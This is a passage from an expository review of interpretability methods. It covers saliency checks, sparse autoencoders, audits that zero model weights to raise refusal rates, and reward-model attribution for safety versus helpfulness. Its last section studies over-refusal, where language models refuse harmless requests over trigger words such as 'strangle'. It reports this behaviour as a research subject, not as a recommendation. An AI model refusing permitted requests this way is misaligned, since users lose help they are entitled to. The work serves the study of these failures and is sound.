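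A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the top layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues also found that randomizing a single layer of ResNet-34 left the network's outputs correlated with the original ones, because some connections bypass the layer. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided BackProp did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse on the weight test.

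This weakens the case against SplitLRP a little, since that test randomized only three layers, but a correlation of 1.00 is still suspicious. Sarpong and Commey call both randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, though even "necessary" is too strong if the test scene has only one object. The tests are most useful for catching a method that ignores the model altogether, and a small difference between two scores on them means little.

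Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) directly disagree with Adebayo. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, they compared several methods on agents that play Atari games and found Guided BackProp the clearest and most stable. One agent scored more than 3,000 points, so nobody suspected a fault. Its network calculated the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action over the others. When the researchers made a saliency map for each, the value map was strong but chaotic, and they traced this to two programming errors.

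Rosynski and colleagues would have missed the errors if they had looked only at the agent's points, which is a good argument for explaining harm and usefulness separately. But they judged the maps by eye, a practice the randomization tests were meant to replace. Their example shows that Guided BackProp can reveal a badly connected network, but not that it can distinguish a critic that relies on the person from one that relies on the tape.

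### Change what the explanation highlights

The randomization tests assess a method in general, but an operator can test one particular explanation by changing what it highlights. If the map highlights the person, the danger rating should fall when the person leaves the aisle and stay about the same when someone removes the tape. If the rating stays at 0.30 after the person has gone, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

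Researchers often skip this step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only 3 came with any further experiment. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three claims of their own on agents that play Atari games. They changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new picture, because covering pixels can produce pictures the game would never show. In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, and many people have concluded that agents learn to aim for such gaps. If they did, the highlight should follow the gap when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways, but its brightness depended heavily on where the gap was.

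The other two tests used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies. One test examined the score displayed on the screen. It was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score, froze it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent played worse to varying degrees, but the score remained about as salient as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one result was statistically significant.

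The last test found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency over 1,000 frames, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached, as one would hope with an agent that avoids them. When the researchers moved each of the five enemies closer or farther away, distance had almost no effect on saliency (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.97). The agent may still have reacted to nearby enemies, but the saliency maps didn't provide evidence that it did.

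So the maps misled people about a reward cue and about a hazard. Two cases are far too few for a comparison, and the agent learned from a single reward, so there was no separate harm score to explain. The hazard example still shows how easily people see what they expect in a danger map.

Sarpong and Commey describe a more gradual version of this check for images. It starts from a blurred picture, restores the parts in order of their supposed importance and plots the prediction after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the prediction should rise quickly.

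### Compare with a random control

Covering any tenth of the picture might lower the danger rating, so the operator should also cover randomly chosen areas of the same size for comparison. If covering those areas lowers the rating just as much, the explanation has failed.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to SAEs by training some with parts that stay random. One version freezes its feature directions at random values. A milder version lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. If the usual quality scores measure what an SAE has learned, ordinary SAEs should score much better than both.

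The difference was often small. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, as estimated by another language model, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit facts. An auditor who found an easily interpretable "danger" feature could not conclude from these scores that the robot's critic used it.

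The milder version is less random than it sounds, however. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a newly learned direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen version did clearly worse on some measures. It explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE and 79% for the milder version, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. The results are better evidence against the quality scores than against SAEs, and the researchers describe them the same way.

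Artificial data with known features allowed a stricter test. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of them and the fourth found 43%. Rarity was not the only cause, because the same three designs still found almost none when every feature was equally common (one found 3 out of 3,200), while the fourth found 99.9%. If an SAE has no feature for a rare harm, its design could therefore be the reason.

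### The audit of neuron selectors

Random controls were central to *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, published July 2026), which tested seven ways of ranking the parts of a language model by importance. Each part was a row of weights that produces one number in a layer's output, and LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. If a ranking is good, the model should do without the lowest-ranked rows. The researchers set the lowest 30% to zero, with no retraining, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.6.

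They also measured how stable each ranking was, by calculating it from 8 samples of text and again from 128 and correlating the two.

| How the rows were ranked | Stability | Perplexity without the "unimportant" rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of the row's output (MeanActivation) | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Size of weights times size of inputs (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
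| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Average of the last two rankings | 0.945 | 66 |
| At random | – | 762,286 |

The two most stable rankings performed extremely badly. MeanActivation measures how active a row is, which hardly changes between text samples, but a row with little activity can be essential. An auditor who repeated the calculation and got nearly the same ranking would have seen no sign of the problem.

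The last line of the table overstates how well LRP identifies rows that can be removed. Eswar and colleagues also removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP did. Perplexity was 459 for the random rows, lower than the 830 for LRP. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, it was 649 for the random rows and 724 for LRP. LRP had identified layers that could lose some rows, but its selection within those layers was no better than chance. Integrated gradients did far better than its matched random rows on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301. LRP was much better at identifying important rows than removable ones. Removing its top 30% raised perplexity to 8.3 million, compared with about 0.5 million for its matched random rows.

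The second half of the audit concerned refusal. The researchers looked for rows whose removal would make a model refuse more harmful requests. For the score to explain, they took the difference between the model's tendency to begin with words such as "Unfortunately" and its tendency to begin with words such as "Sure". They calculated attributions for 64 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests and gave each row the score

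$$S_i=I_i^{\text{harmful}}-I_i^{\text{harmless}}-\lambda L_i.$$

Here $I_i$ is the row's rank, within its layer, for pushing the model towards compliance on one kind of request, and $L_i$ is its rank for predicting ordinary text. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects general language ability. Subtracting the harmless requests removes rows that encourage compliance with every request.

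With the top-scoring rows set to zero, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 82–95% of harmful requests about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matching harmless ones. This worked whether the rows were scored with integrated gradients, LRP or the two combined. Zeroing the rows chosen by MeanActivation instead lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

To test whether the particular rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues again removed random rows from the same layers. They ran this test for LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with three random draws for each type of request.

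| Type of harmful request | Refused without LRP's rows | Refused without random rows from the same layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The figures for LRP come from the best of 36 settings, which inflates them somewhat, but this could hardly explain gaps of 46 to 77 points. For hate, the 54-point gap also exaggerates the effect because removing random rows made the model refuse less. The intact model refused 49% of these requests, and removing LRP's rows raised that rate by about 33 points.

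LRP and integrated gradients both found rows that produce refusal, but the rows were largely different. Of all the rows that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3–6% were on both lists. An explanation can therefore identify rows that change refusal and still omit most of the others that would have the same effect. For this reason, Eswar and colleagues claim only that their rows are sufficient to produce refusal, not that they are necessary.

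The researchers did not run the same search for a useful behaviour. They measured usefulness only through the side effects of changing refusal. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The changes for hate and crime lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to remove so many rows that the model could no longer solve these problems at all. To test usefulness the same way, researchers would look for the rows responsible for, say, correct arithmetic and compare them with random rows from the same layers.

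The first half of the audit isn't a fair substitute, even though it tested predicting text, a general ability that has nothing to do with harm, because its lists were much longer than those for refusal. The two methods' lists overlapped by about 50% for predicting text and 3–6% for refusal. But the lists for predicting text contained 30% of all rows, and two random lists of that size would overlap by 18%. The refusal lists contained 1%, and two random lists of that size would overlap by only 0.5%. Compared with chance, agreement was about 3 times as high for predicting text and 6 to 12 times as high for refusal, which reverses the order. This comparison isn't fair either, because 6 times the 18% expected by chance would be more than 100%.

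### The comparison nobody has run

In a fair test, researchers would train one network with two outputs, or heads, one for harm and one for usefulness. The heads would share all earlier layers and have the same architecture, output function and number of labels. The researchers would explain both with the same tool.

To separate the effect of harm from the effect of rarity, the researchers would train this network in four versions: with both kinds of positive label common, with only harm rare, with only usefulness rare, and with both rare. With 100,000 training cases, common could mean 50% positive labels and rare 1%, or 50,000 and 1,000 positive examples. A fifth version could use only 2,000 cases with 50% positive labels, which also gives each head 1,000 positive examples. This would help to show whether rare events are a problem because they make up a small share of the cases or because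 there are few of them.

A simulated warehouse would help with this, because the researchers would know the true causes. They could make a person and a bin equally large in the picture, and have yellow tape appear near the person as often as a green sign appears near the bin. Calling one output "harm" has no effect on a network trained from scratch, so if the two sides are perfectly symmetrical, any difference between them must be due to chance. Researchers can use the simulation to measure the effects of rarity and output shape, and to find mistakes in the set-up. To find an effect of harm itself, they need real examples, in which harms may be more varied than benefits, or a language model that has already learned about harm from its training text.

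The preference data from Safe RLHF would be a good starting point because it ranks helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Rankings alone can't make an event rare, because every pair has a winner. The data also label each answer safe or unsafe, but annotators would have to add a yes-or-no label for helpfulness, such as whether the answer does what the user asked. The researchers could then select answers so that each label has the share they want. They would also need enough helpful safe answers and unhelpful unsafe ones. Otherwise the helpfulness head could do well by detecting refusals, which are mostly safe and unhelpful.

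Every test case should contain something that matters for harm and something else that matters for usefulness. Yona and Greenfeld use a simpler version of this test, with pictures of a digit and a shape where the correct map depends on the task. For the robot, the harm map should highlight the person and the usefulness map should highlight the bin. If both maps highlight both objects, the tool has failed. This check can reveal that failure without randomizing any weights.

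Harm and usefulness scores can have very different ranges, so the researchers need a measure that makes them comparable. One possibility is

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{named}}-\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{named}}$ is the fall in the score when they replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. $\Delta_{\text{random}}$ is the average fall when they replace equally many inputs at random, and $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ is the fall when they replace everything. If a danger rating falls by 0.24, 0.03 and 0.30 in these three cases, $G$ is 0.7. The replacements should be realistic, such as a harmless sentence in place of a dangerous one, and the measure still has the problems with saturated scores and baselines described earlier.

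Suppose the average of $G$ is 0.70 for common harms, 0.45 for rare harms, 0.72 for common benefits and 0.47 for rare benefits. Rarity lowers the quality of explanations by 0.25 for both harms and benefits, while harm lowers it by only 0.02. Someone who compared rare harms with common benefits, which would be the natural comparison in most real systems, would find a gap of 0.27 and might attribute nearly all of it to harm.

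Such a study needs many cases. If explanations pass a check 80% of the time for one score and 70% for the other, researchers need about 290 cases per score to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also retrain every version several times, since explanations can change with a network's starting weights.

If the tool is an SAE, one SAE trained on the shared layers can serve both heads. Separate SAEs would need equal amounts of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features closely matched those of the large-data SAE with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million, although both SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well. Training one head's SAE on more data could therefore produce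 a difference in features that looks like a difference between harm and usefulness.

The results could point to several causes, depending on which explanations pass the checks:

| Common harm | Rare harm | Common usefulness | Rare usefulness | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | poor | good | poor | rarity |
| poor | poor | good | good | harm itself, as it appears in these data |
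| good | good | poor | poor | usefulness itself, as it appears in these data |
| good | poor | good | good | harm and rarity together |
| poor | poor | poor | poor | an unreliable tool or a poorly trained network |
| good | good | good | good | no effect of harm or rarity here; gaps elsewhere may come from output shape or training |

If the researchers got the fifth result, they would return to the simulation, where they can build a network that they know uses a particular cause and see whether the tool finds it. To measure the effect of output shape, they would repeat the experiment with a different output function on both heads, for example with and without a ceiling.

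The second result might come from the variety of harms grouped under one label rather than from the concept of harm itself. The unsafe label in Safe RLHF covers 14 categories, while the new helpfulness label might cover fewer kinds of success. To test this, the researchers could retrain the harm head on one category at a time, keeping the number of labels unchanged. If its explanations then became as good as those for usefulness, the variety of harms would be the cause, and a usefulness label that covered 14 different kinds of success should cause the same problem.

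## Safety and helpfulness inside reward models

Nobody has published the matched comparison described above. The closest work uses reward models, because their benchmarks separate pairs of answers about safety from pairs about helpfulness. A researcher can therefore apply the same tool to both judgements in one network, as Nadaf did in April 2026 with Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM.

### Splitting a reward by layer

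Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier words, and the MLP component, a small network, processes each position by itself. Every component reads a running total of activations and adds its own output to it. At the last token of the answer, the final total is

$$h=h_0+\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(a_\ell+m_\ell\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial representation of that token, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP components. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant, $r=w\cdot h+b$. Multiplying out gives

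$$r=w\cdot h_0+\sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(w\cdot a_\ell+w\cdot m_\ell\big)+b.$$

Each of the 64 components now has its own term. To explain why one answer scores higher than another, a researcher subtracts the worse answer's terms from the better answer's, which cancels the constant. The models also rescale $h$ to a standard size before computing the reward. Nadaf treats this step as part of $w$, so the terms add up exactly only if the scale is held fixed, even though every component affects the scale.

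A component's term can be very different from its effect. Suppose an early component adds $e$ to the total, and a later component reads $e$ and adds $m(e)$. Attribution credits the early component with $w\cdot e$ alone. If a researcher patches in a different value $e'$, the reward falls by

$$w\cdot(e-e')+w\cdot\big(m(e)-m(e')\big).$$

If $e$ adds only 0.2 points directly, but 5 points from a later component depend on it, attribution gives 0.2 and patching can give 5.2. Patching can also give a smaller number than attribution. If a component adds 5 points directly and later ones make up for 4 of them when it is missing, attribution gives 5 and patching gives 1.

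### Attribution against patching

Nadaf took the first pair of answers in each category and patched all 64 components one at a time, putting activations from the worse answer into the run on the better one. On Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the MLP components of the last three layers contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest effects came from patching the MLP components of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention component (6.09 points).

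The rank correlations between the size of each component's contribution and the size of its patching effect were:

| Kind of pair | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

If attribution predicted patching well, these numbers would be close to 1. For safety they are close to zero, so a component's attributed contribution barely predicts the effect of patching it. For helpfulness they are negative, so components with larger contributions tended to have smaller effects.

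A standard test for the difference between two correlations, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, uses

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_2)-\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_1)}{\sqrt{2/(n-3)}}.$$

With $n=64$, the gap between helpfulness and safety gives a $z$ of about 2.3 for Skywork-Reward and 2.0 for ArmoRM. Both exceed 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, but the test is not valid here because it assumes 64 independent cases. These are 64 connected parts of one network processing one pair of answers. The result might be different for another pair.

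Such a gap means little, because the gap between helpfulness and correctness in ArmoRM also gives a $z$ of 2.3, although both are kinds of usefulness. The agreement between the two models is also weak support. If Nadaf ran them on the same list of pairs, both results come from the same two examples.

Nadaf explains the mismatch between attribution and patching by redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate when a late component changes. Redundancy can't explain the mismatch for the last MLP component, because only the rescaling step comes after it. If 5.60 is the gap between its contributions to the two answers, swapping its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly that much.

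A more likely reason is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It swaps activations only at positions that exist in both answers, while the model computes the reward from the last token. If the better answer is longer, the library does not swap the activations at its last token. Swapping the last MLP component at earlier positions then has no effect, because no later component uses its output at those positions.

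Answer length could account for the gap between the two judgements. The better answer is often a short refusal in a safety pair, but may well be the longer answer in a helpfulness pair. Late components would then show their effect on the safety pair but not on the helpfulness pair, which would lower the helpfulness correlation. Nadaf does not give the lengths of these pairs, so this explanation is a guess, but repeating the test on answers of equal length would show whether it is right.

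The large effects in the first layers are doubtful too. The two answers usually have different words at the same position, so swapping the output of the first layer nearly scrambles the text. The effect of 30.31 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between the two answers in a helpfulness pair.

Another problem with the ArmoRM figures is that Nadaf replaced the model's prompt-dependent weights with a plain average of its 19 objectives. The attributions therefore explain a number that ArmoRM never outputs. The real weights probably differ most from the average on prompts about safety.

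A sound version of this experiment is feasible. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair on one A100, a common research GPU, so 200 pairs for each judgement would take about eight days per model.

### Shared components and shared neurons

Some of Nadaf's other measurements already cover 200 pairs for each judgement. In one, Nadaf applies the weights $w$ to the running total after every layer and records where the gap between the two answers first reaches half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, this happened on average 90% of the way through the network for both helpfulness and safety. In ArmoRM, the averages were 73% for helpfulness and 78% for safety, a difference only about twice its standard error.

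Nadaf also compared the lists of the ten components that contributed most to judgements of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork-Reward, any two of these four lists shared nine or ten components. In ArmoRM, they shared six to eight, whereas two random lists would share one or two. ArmoRM's last MLP component was near the top for both safety and helpfulness, but the next most frequent component for safety was an MLP component only 40% of the way through the network.

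So a reward model with a single output seems to add up its safety and helpfulness judgements in the same place, and one with many objectives seems to do so less. But these lists come from attribution, so they don't show which components either judgement depends on.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by intervening on single neurons. They used three language models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma), not reward models. They trained one copy of each model on preferences for harmlessness and another on preferences for helpfulness, then ranked neurons by how much the training had changed their activations. About 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, were enough to transfer over 90% of the safety gain to a copy without safety training. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

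The rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, but the rankings for reasoning and other skills had much less in common with either. About 15,000 neurons were on both lists. Chen and colleagues swapped the activations of these shared neurons between the two copies and measured the results with the cost model and the reward model from Safe RLHF.

| Model | Helpfulness activations in the safety-trained copy | Safety activations in the helpfulness-trained copy |
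| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral | harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma | harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

The same neurons therefore influence both safety and helpfulness, but each depends on a different pattern of activation in those neurons. An explanation that only names the neurons would be nearly the same for both. It would also have to give the neurons' activations to distinguish safety from helpfulness.

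Harm and helpfulness are scored on different scales, so the much larger fall in harm in the last column doesn't show that safety improved more than helpfulness declined. The test prompts were also designed to draw out harmful answers. On such prompts, a reward model for helpfulness partly rewards complying with harmful requests, so its score is not independent of harm.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this question in reward models, with a design much closer to a matched comparison than Nadaf's. They trained one reward model on helpfulness preferences, one on harmlessness preferences and one on both, all from the same starting network. They did this for six small networks with three random seeds each, which makes 54 reward models. In each model, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation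 on the relevant data, then measured how accurately the model still picked the better answer.

The method worked for both models. Removing the harmlessness model's top neurons lowered its accuracy on safety tests by an average of 12 points, and removing the helpfulness model's top neurons lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7. The harmlessness model had more accuracy to lose, because it started from an average of about 71% on its own tests and the helpfulness model started from about 51%. The larger drop therefore does not show that harmlessness depends more on a few neurons.

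Tanwar and Atanasova also report that each set of neurons often works against the other goal, because removing the set can raise accuracy on tests of that goal. Their detailed results suggest a less interesting explanation. The table shows four of the tests. Each has two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the two LLMBar tests, the worse answer looks helpful but is misleading or of poor quality.

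| Test | Helpfulness model, before and after removal | Harmlessness model, before and after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87% → 69% | 18% → 35% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 96% → 74% | 16% → 34% |
| LLMBar, similar instructions | 23% → 31% | 74% → 62% |
| LLMBar, written by hand | 21% → 31% | 65% → 57% |

Every figure moves towards 50%. A damaged model guesses more, which lowers its accuracy where it was usually right and raises it where it was usually wrong. The harmlessness model's gains on AlpacaEval therefore don't show that its neurons had been suppressing helpfulness.

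The patching results are better evidence of a conflict. Nearly half of the neurons on the helpfulness list were also on the harmlessness list. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced these neurons' activations in the model trained on both goals, and activations from the helpfulness model had the opposite effect to those from the harmlessness model. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern in language models.

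Two random lists of this length would share a tenth of their neurons, so the overlap is about five times what chance would give. Some of it may still be an artefact of ranking neurons by average activation, because a neuron that is active on almost any text has a high average on both kinds of data, whether or not it matters to either judgement. Average activation also did very badly in the audit by Eswar and colleagues.

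It is also unclear how much the harmlessness model had learned about harm. It was right on 97% of pairs where the better answer was a refusal, but on only 12% of pairs where the better answer complied. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that look harmful, it scored 99% and 6%. A model that just preferred refusals would do about as well, so the harmlessness model's "harmlessness" neurons may instead detect refusals.

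Nadaf found broadly similar directions for the four judgements, but this doesn't rule out a conflict between safety and helpfulness. Each direction is the average difference between the final activations of the better and the worse answers for one judgement. The cosine similarities between directions were 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward and 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. A reward model that ranks both safety pairs and helpfulness pairs correctly must, on average, have higher activations along $w$ for the better answer in both cases. That alone makes the directions similar at the last layer, however much the two goals conflict on some prompts.

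### Low rewards for harmful and for useless answers

When a reward model gives a single number, a low score can mean that an answer is dangerous or merely bad. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using ten reward models, including Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

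Of two reward models from the same developer, one gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code, which are harmless but useless as an answer. The researchers see traces of harmlessness training in the first model's lowest-scoring tokens and of helpfulness training in the second's. An auditor who explained only the low score would not know whether it reflected harmfulness or unhelpfulness.

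The bottom of the lists also contained false causes of the same kind as the yellow tape. One model scored "pathologist" about as low as "killers". Several words for minority groups were also near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models learn from. A reward model could then give a harmless answer a lower score because it mentions a group of people.

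To find out how finely the models separate good words from bad ones, the researchers used a word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5. They fitted one line to the models' scores for positive words and another to their scores for negative words. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models, which means that going from mildly to strongly positive changed the score more than going from mildly to strongly negative.

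The asymmetry mostly follows the framing of the question rather than the difference between good and bad things, so it is weak evidence that reward models are less sensitive to harm than to merit. The question had asked for something great, which made all negative words wrong answers, and there is little reason for a model to rank wrong answers carefully. When the question asked for the worst thing ever instead, negative words became the right answers, and their line was steeper on average. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal, so it is less consistent than the original effect.

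Attributions tend to be small wherever a reward model's score changes little, whether the answer is dangerous or useless, and this could affect explanations. An auditor comparing explanations of harm with explanations of usefulness should therefore choose answers from similar parts of the score range.

Christian and colleagues worry that the way companies collect preferences makes the problem worse for safety. Raters usually say which answer is better, not which is worse, and this might leave reward models not sensitive enough to differences between bad answers. With only two answers, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the wording could matter only by changing what raters pay attention to. Psychological experiments have found such an effect in people's choices, but nobody seems to have tested whether it carries over to reward models by training one on each wording.

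The models also favoured common words. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for the "worst thing" question, in five for "greatest thing" and in two for "best thing". A rare word can therefore lower a score slightly for reasons unrelated to harm or usefulness.

### Features for safety

Sparse autoencoders can look for the reasons behind a low score without a list of words. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers chosen for their relevance to safety. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the network, using general text first and the safety data afterwards. To find features related to safety, they gave each feature $i$ the score

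$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are its total activation on the preferred and on the rejected answers. The constant $C$ prevents features that are hardly ever active from getting extreme scores. With totals of 400 and 100 and a $C$ of 100, for example, the score is 0.5. A language model, GPT-4o, then rated how closely the features with the strongest contrast were related to safety, and 32 features with the top rating remained.

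To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most clearly teach safety, swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels of those pairs, and trained a new reward model. If the features are specific to safety, accuracy should fall on safety tests but not on ordinary chat. The table gives the results for the smaller model with 5% of the labels swapped.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on chat |
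| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the reward gap between the answers | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By scores from GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered accuracy on safety to 83.1%. An SAE trained only on general text was much less precise when 0.5% of labels were swapped (91.1%). This fits the earlier finding that SAEs need examples of a rare subject to learn good features for it.

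The reverse edit, removing the 4% of pairs that least fitted the safety features, raised accuracy on safety slightly, from 92.3% to 94.2%. Some of these pairs had plainly wrong labels. In one, the preferred answer explained how to misuse someone's personal information without getting caught, while the rejected answer advised against it.

These experiments show that the features are good at finding training examples about safety, but not that a finished reward model uses them to score an answer, which an explanation would have to establish. Shi and colleagues tested this in one small experiment. They multiplied the activation of a single safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The scores of the preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

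The rise of 1.04 is evidence that the safety scores respond to this feature. The chat figure is less informative, because multiplying a feature that is close to zero by five leaves it close to zero. A full comparison would also need a helpfulness feature with the opposite pattern. Shi and colleagues looked only for safety features and left helpfulness to future work. The same method would work with pairs about helpfulness, where swapping the labels should lower accuracy on chat but not on safety.

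The names of the features can mislead. GPT-4o described the feature with the highest contrast score as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet its score of 0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred answers as in rejected ones. This may be because refusals often name the thing they refuse. Another feature, labelled "harmful or unsafe content", is in the group for unsafe behaviour, although a human annotator described it as active in text about avoiding violence. The names describe topics, so an operator who took one as the reason for a low score could get the direction of the effect wrong.

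Nadaf's library is designed to fill this gap by comparing each feature's direction with the weights $w$, but Nadaf has not yet applied it to a trained SAE. This comparison would not work directly for Shi and colleagues' features, because a quarter of the network comes after them and can change how they affect the score.

### Explanations in words

A different approach tests reasons written in plain language, without examining the inside of the network. In *RewardExplainer* (September 2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained language models to compare two answers and state why a reward model scored one higher. Each reason must pass two tests. Another language model adds the behaviour named in the reason to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

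For a question about why cattle can fly, for example, the proposed reason was that the better answer responds directly before giving context. The reason passed because adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct reply to the end of the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

This tests faithfulness rather than plausibility, and most reasons fail. On the reward model FsfairX, 36% of GPT-4o's reasons passed both edits. He and colleagues then trained their own explainers to prefer reasons that had passed, and the best one reached 48%. On two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%. The test is lenient, since even a tiny change in the right direction counts.

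He and colleagues report these rates for each reward model, but not separately for safety and helpfulness. They come closest with a list of 15 general preferences, distilled from explanations of 100 pairs scored by a model named RM-Mistral-7B. One is a safety preference, for answers that point out risks and steer the user towards a safer course. The others concern things such as answering directly, giving examples or using a friendly tone. The list gives no success rate for any single preference.

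Sorting the existing results by type would be easy but might not be enough. The main test covers 300 pairs with three reasons each. If one reason in 15 concerned safety, there would be only about 60 safety reasons, and the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more. The edits could also bias the test against safety reasons, because removing caution from a safe answer may require the editing model to write dangerous instructions. If it refuses, a correct reason could fail the test.

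## Explaining a language model's refusal

Unlike a reward model, a language model does not output a score when it refuses a request. A researcher therefore first has to choose a number for the tools to explain, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sorry". That number may not reflect a judgement that the request is harmful.

### Trigger words

The cause of a needless refusal often seems obvious. If a model refuses to say how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, the word "strangle" is probably the cause. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 340 harmless requests of this kind and marked the words in each that might cause a refusal. They tested whether three attribution methods, applied to Llama-3.1-8B, picked out the marked words. Accuracy was 0.82 for SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, 0.76 for integrated gradients, and 0.71 for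 feature ablation, which masks one token at a time.

These figures measure agreement with annotators, who marked words that look alarming to a person, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they measure plausibility. One request is to translate "How to make a bomb" into Spanish. If the annotators marked "bomb" but the model reacted to "how to make", a faithful method would lose points for highlighting "how to make". A list of alarming words might score well without access to the model. To test whether a highlighted word caused the refusal, one could change that word, change a random word instead as a control, and compare how often the model refuses.

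The ranking of the three methods is also uncertain, because the paper does not say how many requests the researchers scored. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the 340 harmless requests, so it refused about 29. If the researchers scored only those 29, SHAP's lead over feature ablation is about three requests. If they scored all 340, most of the explanations are for refusals that never happened.

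Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, looked for words that trigger refusals in 25 models, including some whose weights are not public. For each model they trained a small classifier to predict which requests the model would refuse, then applied integrated gradients to the classifier. The attributions therefore explain the classifier, which might predict a refusal from the word "sneak" even if the model itself reacts to the whole sentence.

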